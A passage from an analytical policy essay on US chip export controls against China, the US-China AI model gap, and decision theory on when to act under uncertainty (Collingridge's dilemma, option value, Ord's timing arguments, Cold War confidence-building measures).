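Chinese companies also found ways around the American rules. Epoch AI estimated the amount of computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 in two ways, using the chips missing from legal supply chains and the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. Combining the two estimates gives the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. This would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect.

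Renting chips was easier and appeared to be legal. The October 2023 rule stopped exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for" a Chinese company, but did not clearly stop the company from using them over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The American government took three years to respond fully to this displacement. In January 2025 it published a rule requiring licences for chip exports worldwide, but in May a new administration said it would not enforce the rule.

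The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. The government says renting computing power to them had been illegal since 2023, although it had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not covered. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that American officials were divided over it.

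Distillation means sending a stronger model a great many questions and training another model on its answers, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called this the core of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations.

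The chip controls made distillation more attractive, but some companies would probably have done it anyway because it saves money. Distillation is much more useful for keeping up with the leader than for getting ahead.

### China's chips

Production figures from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, are the best evidence that the controls have limited China. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output for the year has the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

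Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese factories can make enough for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

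Confident forecasts about a rival's industry have been wrong before, as General Groves's was about the Soviet bomb. China's largest memory maker may increase the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI also considered a much more optimistic case, in which Chinese production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. But even then, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

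China was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls, and set up a national investment fund for the purpose in 2014. Critics of the controls can point out that Huawei's output has nearly doubled in a year, and that Nvidia has lost a Chinese market where it once had a 95 per cent share. But the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that Beijing would probably create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States sold, and that the controls on chipmaking machines are what limit supply (IFP).

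Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the first part of that argument. If 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, they had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. A government that cared only about computing power would have let them in. But the controls may have made Beijing unwilling to rely on American suppliers, so its behaviour in 2026 can't show what it would have done if the United States had never restricted sales.

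### China's models

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

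Other measurements differ on whether the gap is growing. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and found the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that independent measurements showed it staying roughly constant. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap had "closed almost completely". Stanford put the gap at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026).

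Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap between models in different units, either test scores or months. A small difference in scores can reflect a long delay. If the best models' scores on a test rise by 5 per cent a year, a model seven months behind will score only about 3 per cent lower.

The gap also depends on what the test covers and when researchers run it. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of general ability. By September it was ninth, after American companies had released newer models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. In a test by the British and American governments, the best American models took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

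By November 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on the general index and the best American one 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the Chinese lag could reach nine months, and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had delayed releases because it had less access to chips. This is the most direct sign that the controls are affecting Chinese models, but it is one report about one company. American developers were also making distillation harder at about the same time.

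China appears to be about two years behind the United States in computing power but only seven months behind in models. New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so a sevenfold difference equals about two years of growth. Distillation, rented chips and published research could help explain why China's models are not further behind. American computing power is also divided among several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers rather than to train models.

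By the same arithmetic, the controls have set China's computing power back by about nine months if it would otherwise have had twice as much, and by a year and a half if it would have had four times as much. The delay to its models would probably be shorter, because copying makes up for some of the missing chips. Nobody can say how long either delay has been, because nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls, how hard it would have pushed its own chipmakers or how much its developers would have copied. The evidence that the controls limited China's computing power is therefore much better than the evidence that they held back its models.

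### Has the race slowed down?

Holding back one competitor doesn't necessarily slow a race, especially if the other is ahead. American companies have built all the leading models since 2023, and they compete with each other as well as with China.

The controls may have slightly sped up the building of data centres outside China. By May 2026 chip production had become a limit on how fast anyone could build them, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. If factories can make only 100 chips and China would have bought ten of them, a ban leaves 100 for everyone else instead of 90. In that situation the controls mostly change who gets the chips, and the world builds just as much. They could have reduced the total only when factories had capacity to spare.

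Supporters' better argument is that with a longer lead, the United States could develop AI more carefully. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues that democracies should keep their lead over China as large as possible, to give them "breathing room" to slow down.

So far its lead has not persuaded the United States to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian described asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that people who fear losing to China keep finding new reasons to worry, such as China's electricity supply or its engineers, even when Chinese models are well behind.

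The reaction to Kimi K3 supports Qian's argument. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, but on 17 July Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), six days before the British and American governments' hacking results came out. If a single release can have this effect, a lead of 12 months may not feel much safer than one of seven. Leaders might still use a lead of several years, but the controls have never produced one.

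### Has conflict become more likely?

Nobody seems to have measured how the controls have affected the risk of war, and they could plausibly have raised or lowered it. Slower Chinese progress in AI might calm Americans who fear a sudden shift in power. It might also alarm Chinese leaders who expect to fall further behind, and predictions of preventive war over AI apply to that situation.

This is more worrying because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan. If China cannot buy those chips, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories. It still has a good deal to lose. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors, which include the ordinary chips in cars and appliances.

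There is better evidence about the economic conflict. Each government learned that it could hurt the other by restricting exports, and in October 2025 they came close to a much larger trade war before both backed down. Trump and Xi Jinping have met several times since, and the controls did not prevent official talks on AI in 2024. Restrictions can also give governments something to bargain with, as they did in November 2025, when the United States postponed its rule on subsidiaries and China suspended its mineral controls.

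But these deals have been brief, and they have mostly restored trade that earlier measures had interrupted. The current truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on China. China still bans mineral exports for American military use. The evidence suggests that the controls added to a cycle of economic retaliation, but it does not show that they have brought the two countries closer to war.

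The controls have probably made it harder to reach a treaty limiting the training of powerful AI, because such a treaty would need a count of each side's chips. Smuggling has put a large but unknown number of chips in places that their owners have good reason to hide. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign sales records will also cover a smaller share of the chips it has.

### Would earlier or later have been better?

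Acting earlier would have made the controls on memory more effective. The United States restricted chips in October 2022 but did not restrict high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. Before the memory rules took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If the United States had restricted memory and chips together, the shortage might have come about two years sooner, although Chinese memory makers would also have had a reason to start work on high-bandwidth memory sooner.

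The machines that print circuits on chips are a good example of early denial. The Dutch company ASML has never delivered its most advanced model to China, partly because of American pressure that began before 2022. These machines are harder to smuggle than chips, which fit in a suitcase, because each one is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce a replacement until after 2030.

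Waiting would have let officials learn more about what to restrict. In October 2022 few people outside the industry knew how much the best models would depend on computing power. This was much clearer by 2024, but Chinese companies could by then have bought two more years' worth of the best chips. They would also have relied more on Nvidia's software, which might have made a later ban more painful.

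Imposing the chip controls earlier or later would probably have had little effect on the speed of the race. Its recent pace owes more to ChatGPT's success and to competition among American companies than to the chips China bought.

The effect on the risk of conflict is harder to judge. The United States imposed the 2022 controls without negotiating with China, at a time when Chinese companies badly wanted American chips. It could have offered continued sales in return for limits on military use. By the time it offered better chips in 2026, the Chinese government was already trying to do without them, so the offer was worth less. But a deal in 2022 would have required a way to check what China's army was doing in civilian data centres, and neither government had a method the other would have accepted.

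## When should study give way to action?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that by the time people know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The United States faced this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, over its chip controls, because waiting for better evidence would have let China buy more of the best chips.

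### Living with the dilemma

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also proposed ways to live with his dilemma, though most people who cite him mention only the dilemma itself. Since nobody can foresee every harm, he wanted governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes can be found quickly and fixed cheaply. He was wary of anything that takes a long time to build, comes in large units, costs a lot up front and needs special infrastructure. Dreadnoughts had all four faults, and Germany even had to widen the Kiel Canal so that its new ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea.

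He also described a trap he called the "hedging circle". Energy planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they assume demand will grow quickly and build power stations to match. Plentiful supply then encourages people to use more energy, and the forecast comes true. Military planners can fall into the same trap. If they buy missiles in case a rival does, and the rival responds by buying its own, their forecast will look right even if the rival had not planned to buy any.

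Some of Collingridge's critics say that he treated technology and society as separate. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), find that the dilemma depends on assumptions about time, knowledge and who holds power, and they question all three.

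The history of weapons gives further reason to treat the dilemma as a tendency rather than a law. Senator Brooke understood the main danger of multiple warheads before the United States deployed them, and governments banned blinding lasers after working models existed. But Collingridge's remedies are harder for rival states to use. A government can choose small, flexible power stations whatever its neighbours build, but it may not feel safe choosing a weapon that is easy to give up.

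### What waiting is worth

Economists analyse delay more exactly using option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 per cent.

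Building the factory now would bring an average profit of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, would bring $386, because the owner avoids being stuck with a factory that loses money. If the factory cost less than $642, the owner should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price.

Waiting has this extra value only under three conditions listed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries: uncertainty, a step that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn more. If study can't teach the government anything, there is no reason to wait for it. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke, later the head of the US central bank, gave a rule for when to stop waiting: a firm should invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of waiting. Pindyck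 notes that option value matters less when there is little time to delay, for example when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. Rival states often believe they are in that position.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had used the same reasoning to argue for restraint. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't undo development. Suppose development is equally likely to turn out to be worth 60 more than preservation or 40 less. Developing now is worth 10 more than preservation on average. Waiting to find out, then developing only if it is worth more, is worth 30 more on average, so the option value is 20.

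Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that this is the same quantity that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use in their theory of business investment. If A and B are the uncertain values of two choices, and E means the average over what might happen, then:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the result of choosing now. The difference is never negative.

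Option value is a reason to delay whichever step cannot be undone, whether that step is restraining a weapon or developing it. In 1981 Israel could have put off bombing the Osirak reactor, at least until the reactor started running, but could not undo the bombing, so option value favoured more study. In 1970 the United States could have halted its tests of multiple warheads and resumed them at any time. Option value favoured acting early in that case, because once the tests were finished, no later ban could remove the knowledge gained from them.

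Acting and waiting often both have effects that cannot be undone. Pindyck (1998) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that a policy against pollution commits money that nobody can recover, which is a reason to wait, but that pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act now.

In his simplest model, which treats the policy as permanent, the government should wait to act until the expected benefit is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, rather than act as soon as the two are equal. Here γ is a number above 1 that falls as the future harm becomes more uncertain. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and a harm that is as likely to grow as to shrink, typical yearly swings of 10 per cent in the harm raise the required benefit to about 1.4 times the cost, and swings of 20 per cent raise it to twice the cost.

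That argument for patience is strong, but it assumes the government can adopt the policy at any later date. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims reports that the cost of being stuck with a policy often matters more than permanent environmental damage, then re-examines that result for cases with a tipping point, beyond which the damage is irreversible. An arms race can have a tipping point too. Irreversible harm outweighs the reasons to wait when the harm is large, when the chance to prevent it may soon disappear, and when the government could drop its policy with little loss if the danger turned out not to be real.

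### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a government fears a vicious cycle that would do it 100 units of harm, and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that one will arise. Acting now costs the equivalent of 5 units and halves the harm if the danger is real. If the danger is not real, acting now has a 20 per cent chance of starting a cycle.

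Acting now then has an expected loss of 37, made up of the 5 spent, 20 for the harm that remains if the danger is real (0.4 × 50), and 12 for the risk of backfire (0.6 × 0.2 × 100). Never acting has an expected loss of 40.

The government could instead wait until it knows whether the danger is real, but by then it may be too late to act. Let q be the chance that it can still act. If the danger is real, the government loses 55 if it can still act and 100 if it can't. If the danger is not real, it does nothing and loses nothing. The expected loss is 0.4 × [55q + 100(1 − q)], or 40 − 18q. Waiting is better than acting now if q is above about 17 per cent.

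If acting now could not backfire, it would cost only 25, and waiting would be better only if q were above 83 per cent. A government therefore needs to study how its plan could go wrong as carefully as it studies the danger. Past cases suggest that the risk of backfire depends heavily on how the action is taken.

The government can also try to extend the time it has to act by paying for preparatory action, which gives it more options later without committing anyone to restraint. If spending 2 raises q from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected loss from waiting falls by 5.4, more than twice the amount spent.

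| Choice | Expected loss, with backfire risk | Expected loss, without backfire risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 40 | 40 |
| Act now | 37 | 25 |
| Wait, with a 50 per cent chance that the window stays open | 31 | 31 |
| Spend 2 to raise that chance to 80 per cent, then wait | 27.6 | 27.6 |

Preparing and waiting is the best choice in the first column. In the second column, acting now is still slightly better, so preparation does not justify delaying a step that is safe and useful.

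Evidence is usually imperfect, which is the most important thing the example leaves out. Suppose further study gives the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the danger is real. The government will then sometimes ignore a real danger and sometimes act against a false one. The expected loss from waiting becomes 40 − 11.4q, and waiting is worthwhile only if q is above 26 per cent. If study gives the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, q must be above 63 per cent. With evidence that poor, a government gains little by waiting even if it has plenty of time.

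The example also treats learning whether the danger is real and the closing of the window as separate events, but both can happen at once. A successful flight test of a missile with several warheads would have proved that the danger was real and ended the best chance of a ban. The q in the formula is the chance that the window is still open if the danger is real, which may be much lower than the overall chance that it is open.

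Late action may also be less effective. If it could prevent only a quarter of the harm instead of half, q would need to be above 37.5 per cent, even with perfect evidence. Expected losses are also a poor guide when nuclear war is a possible outcome, because a government that loses everything can't offset that loss with better results later.

### Which work to do early

"Acting" and "studying" each cover many kinds of work, and some can be delayed with less loss than others. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out a way to sort them in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are those that could destroy humanity or its long-term prospects.

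Ord begins with a reason for delay that he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is, or how best to reduce it. Someone who spends ten years on a particular safety method may find that it addressed the wrong problem, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done too early would be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

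Other kinds of work are more valuable early. It's better to correct a mistaken plan before people have followed it for years. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Some work also multiplies, such as recruiting people who will recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent on this could produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some projects have many stages that people must finish in order, which Ord calls serial depth, so adding more people at the end won't help much. He was least sure how many years these stages require.

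He concluded that early on, people should mostly build general resources and choose a direction, and leave most specific work until later. But he allowed that some specific research may be necessary early, to find out whether a risk is real or to persuade other researchers to take it seriously.

A government worried about a new weapon should train inspectors and diplomats before anyone knows exactly what a treaty should cover. It should also start work on inspection methods before it needs them, because a method may take ten years to develop and test. It can wait to draft detailed limits on a design that engineers may soon abandon.

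Part of Ord's 2014 argument depended on having plenty of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave 2040 as the date by which human-level AI was 50 per cent likely. His argument still applies, but AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, so specific work has become urgent sooner.

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) argues that nobody should plan around a single date. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were badly designed. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon, also gives a wide range. He thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that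 it will arrive by then and a 10 per cent chance that it will take more than about 25 years.

Ord warns against responding to this uncertainty by picking the most convenient date in the range, or by waiting until the date is clear. A mayor whose experts see a 20 per cent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year can't ignore the risk just because the eruption may not happen. As for waiting, Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events have begun, when only crude, hurried responses will be left.

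In the worked example's terms, he is saying that q is low for anyone who waits to learn the date. Some study is still useful. Researchers may never agree on when superintelligence will arrive, but they can find out in a year or two whether an inspector could tell what a data centre is doing.

Ord recommends hedging by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives soon. He thinks governments do too little of this, while some AI safety specialists do too much and neglect work that takes longer. For example, a book started now would take about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book still has 80 per cent of its expected value. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* agrees that postponing such work can have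 drawbacks, even if people later turn out to have had plenty of time.

Planning for a range of dates also means preferring measures that will still work if circumstances change. Ord notes that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to respond to the chip controls by building its own industry, and might have overtaken the United States. He says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. The controls could therefore be sensible if advanced AI arrives by 2028 but a mistake if it arrives in 2035.

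### The danger of acting alone

Even a careful government should hesitate if others have seen the same evidence and decided against acting. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, whoever is most optimistic about the step decides whether it happens. Such steps therefore happen too often, even if all the members mean well.

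Suppose ten governments could each bomb a suspected weapons site, and bombing it would be a mistake. Each decides independently and has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. The chance that at least one bombs the site is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The same problem arises with publishing a dangerous discovery, because one careless scientist can reveal what all the others have kept secret.

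Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of a group share what they know and, if they still disagree, follow something like the majority view. If that isn't possible, a government that wants to act should ask why nobody else has. The others may have less at stake, or may have noticed a problem it missed. Before Israel bombed Osirak, for example, France's opinion of how hard it would be to divert fuel deserved some weight, because French technicians worked there. But France had sold Iraq the reactor, so it wasn't neutral.

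Governments that rely on the same faulty intelligence will tend to make the same mistake, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than it seems. When every member has a veto, however, a single government's mistake can block a good treaty. If ten governments must all approve the treaty, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, the treaty fails 65 per cent of the time. The consensus rule at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons therefore makes doing too little much more likely than doing too much.

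The curse is therefore a good reason not to take risky, irreversible steps alone. It is a much weaker objection to steps that a government can take at home and later undo, such as funding research or delaying its own weapon.

### How much evidence to ask for

Governments now face this problem with AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI is improving faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Governments that act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report brings together the evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes.

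In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should act on evidence, because a rule based on a mistaken idea of the risk can do harm of its own or use up political support that a better rule would need. They also think policy should help produce that evidence rather than wait for it, for example by requiring AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and by protecting outside researchers who test AI systems.

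In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking was harmful, and they benefited from the delay. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so if governments require proof of harm before they make any rules, the companies have a reason not to look for it.

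Both groups want early rules that make companies disclose information, so they agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. They differ mainly over what should happen while researchers investigate. Requiring proof of harm makes the public bear the risk during that time, while requiring proof of safety makes developers and their customers bear the losses from delay. More evidence can't settle who should bear these burdens, because that is partly a question of fairness.

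Because inspections can give away military secrets, governments may have to decide on worse evidence about each other than about companies at home.

### Agreeing in advance on a threshold

People who disagree about the danger can compromise by agreeing now on what would change their minds. In an "if-then" commitment, a company or government promises to take a particular precaution if a test shows a particular capability. For example, a developer might promise that if its model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it won't release the model until safeguards prevent this. A statement from an Indian contributor to the safety report's launch, carried by AAP, lists such commitments among its practical approaches.

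These commitments address the Collingridge dilemma. People can make them while the technology is still easy to change, but need not take the precaution unless the danger appears. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely should expect to give up little by making the promise.

Setting the threshold is difficult, however. If a capability doubles every four months and the precaution takes a year to put in place, the capability will grow eightfold in that time. A government that wants to be safe must therefore start when the capability is at an eighth of the dangerous level. Many people will then think it is a false alarm, because nothing dangerous has happened yet. According to the statement in AAP, methods of managing AI risk are also still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks.

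A promise that one competitor makes alone is also easy to abandon. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But TIME reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic argued that stopping would achieve little if its rivals carried on. A company that believes this has a sensible reason to break its promise, and a state in an arms race would have the same reason.

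Threshold commitments between rivals need to bind both sides and depend on something both can see. Both sides could see missile flight tests in 1970, but a score on a private test of an AI model can serve this purpose only if the rival has some reason to trust whoever ran the test.

### The choices in 2026

People who want the strongest restraint call for a ban on superintelligence. In October 2025, an open statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on large-scale risks, called for prohibiting its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord similarly called for a moratorium, which would last until society found a compelling reason to lift it, rather than a pause, which would end automatically.

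Option value gives the proposed moratorium some support, because a society that holds back can build superintelligence later but may not be able to undo it once it exists. This argument holds only if the moratorium doesn't make the later choice worse. According to the summary accompanying Wiblin's interview, a moratorium could backfire by provoking a backlash, letting companies stockpile computing power, or leaving many of them just below the limit and ready to race when it ends. But it could also become normal over time, discourage speculative investment and grow easier to maintain. The restrictions could extend to the few companies that make chipmaking machines, which would slow the build-up of computing power.

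Ord also argues in the interview that people underestimate moral change. A century ago, many intellectuals expected societies to breed or engineer better humans as soon as they knew how. Scientists have since gained much of that ability, but hardly anyone uses it, mainly because people came to think it wrong. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because a state that refrains from cloning people does not fear losing a war to a neighbour that does it. A moral norm against cloning therefore has much less to overcome than one against a militarily useful technology.

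In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping AI development untenable and proposes starting with laws that make companies disclose more about their models. Governments could then add narrower rules as they learned which risks were real. This keeps their options open, but it depends on them acting quickly when the evidence arrives.

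Others would rather prepare society than restrain the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect institutions to determine how quickly AI has its effects, and they stress resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover. Better defences against hackers, for instance, are useful whether or not superintelligence is near. But such defences may do little to reassure a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage.

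Opponents of early rules think the rules would do more harm than the dangers they address. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. His firm helps fund Leading the Future, an American political group that has campaigned against state AI laws and spent heavily in 2026 against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. The group says it wants a single national policy, so it doesn't oppose every rule.

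Much of this disagreement comes from putting different numbers into a calculation like the worked example. If the chance that the danger is real is 10 per cent instead of 40, acting now has an expected loss of 28 and never acting has an expected loss of 10, so someone who believes this can reasonably oppose restraint. If the chance is 40 per cent but the danger would cause a loss of 1,000, while a backfire would still cause a loss of 100, waiting for perfect evidence is better than acting now only if q is above 92 per cent. Someone who fears human extinction will therefore want to act early even if the evidence is poor. They should also check whether a backfire could do just as much harm, for example if a ban drove the work into secret military projects.

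### Signs that study has stopped paying

Researchers nearly always learn something from more study, so that alone doesn't justify delaying action. In the worked example, the first year of study gives evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. A second year raises this to 80 per cent, but a third adds only three percentage points. Meanwhile, the chance that there is still time to act falls by ten percentage points a year.

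| When the government decides | Evidence is right | Window still open | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 70% | 80% | 33.5 |
| After two years | 80% | 70% | 32.0 |
| After three years | 83% | 60% | 32.6 |

The government should decide after two years. It would know more after three, but the extra knowledge would be worth less than the chance to act that it would lose by waiting. Nobody can measure these quantities so precisely in practice, but there are some signs to look for.

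The clearest reason to act without further study is that no likely result would change the decision. If a government would fund better inspection methods whether the danger were 20 or 60 per cent likely, it doesn't need a better estimate before it starts. It may still need a better estimate before it signs a treaty or bombs a reactor.

Another sign that it is time to act is that debate no longer changes forecasters' estimates, as happened with long-term risks in the 2022 forecasting tournament. More argument of the same kind would probably not have helped there, though a new experiment might have. A government should also be suspicious when people who ask for more evidence can't say what would satisfy them, just as officials in Washington couldn't tell Qian how large a lead over China would be enough.

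The most urgent sign that study should give way to action is that the next decisive evidence will be the event that ends the chance to act. By the spring of 1970, the Senate did not need to know whether the Soviet Union would copy the American missile, because the only way to find out for certain was to deploy it.

Study is still worthwhile when a quick, cheap check could reverse the decision. A few good spies in Germany before 1944 would have cost the Allies very little compared with the Manhattan Project.

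## What can states usefully do before the evidence is in?

Before governments know whether a danger is real, they can arrange ways to talk in a crisis and learn how to check what a rival is doing. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test. Preparatory actions include research on how to detect banned weapons. Both sound almost free of risk, and enough time has passed to check how Cold War examples turned out.

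### A direct line after Cuba

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev could not reach each other quickly. A long letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his reports home by commercial telegraph, giving them to a messenger on a bicycle. When Soviet leaders decided to withdraw their missiles, they announced it on Radio Moscow to save time.

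The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to translate accurately. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had proposed such a link before the crisis, but the governments built one only after the crisis frightened them.

Comparing Cold War confidence-building measures with the new AI talks, Lonergan (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that the United States used its hotline to Moscow to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an American intervention.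 Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria. The fighting stopped that day. Nobody can say how much the hotline helped, because both governments also had ambassadors and strong reasons to stay out of the war.

The superpowers later added other channels. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American election, President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the election. Much of the interference had already happened by then.

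### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other by cutting across each other's paths, aiming guns and shining searchlights at the other ship's bridge. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the Walker, collided with two different Soviet ships in two days. The United States proposed talks the next year, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, shortly after one of its destroyers had collided with a British aircraft carrier.

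The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks. It did not limit how many ships either navy could have or where it could send them. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints, which let them settle most cases without involving politicians.

In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, but relations had also been better for part of that time, and Soviet crews had become more experienced. The agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Americans were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed. The following year the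 two governments agreed on rules for that kind of passage.

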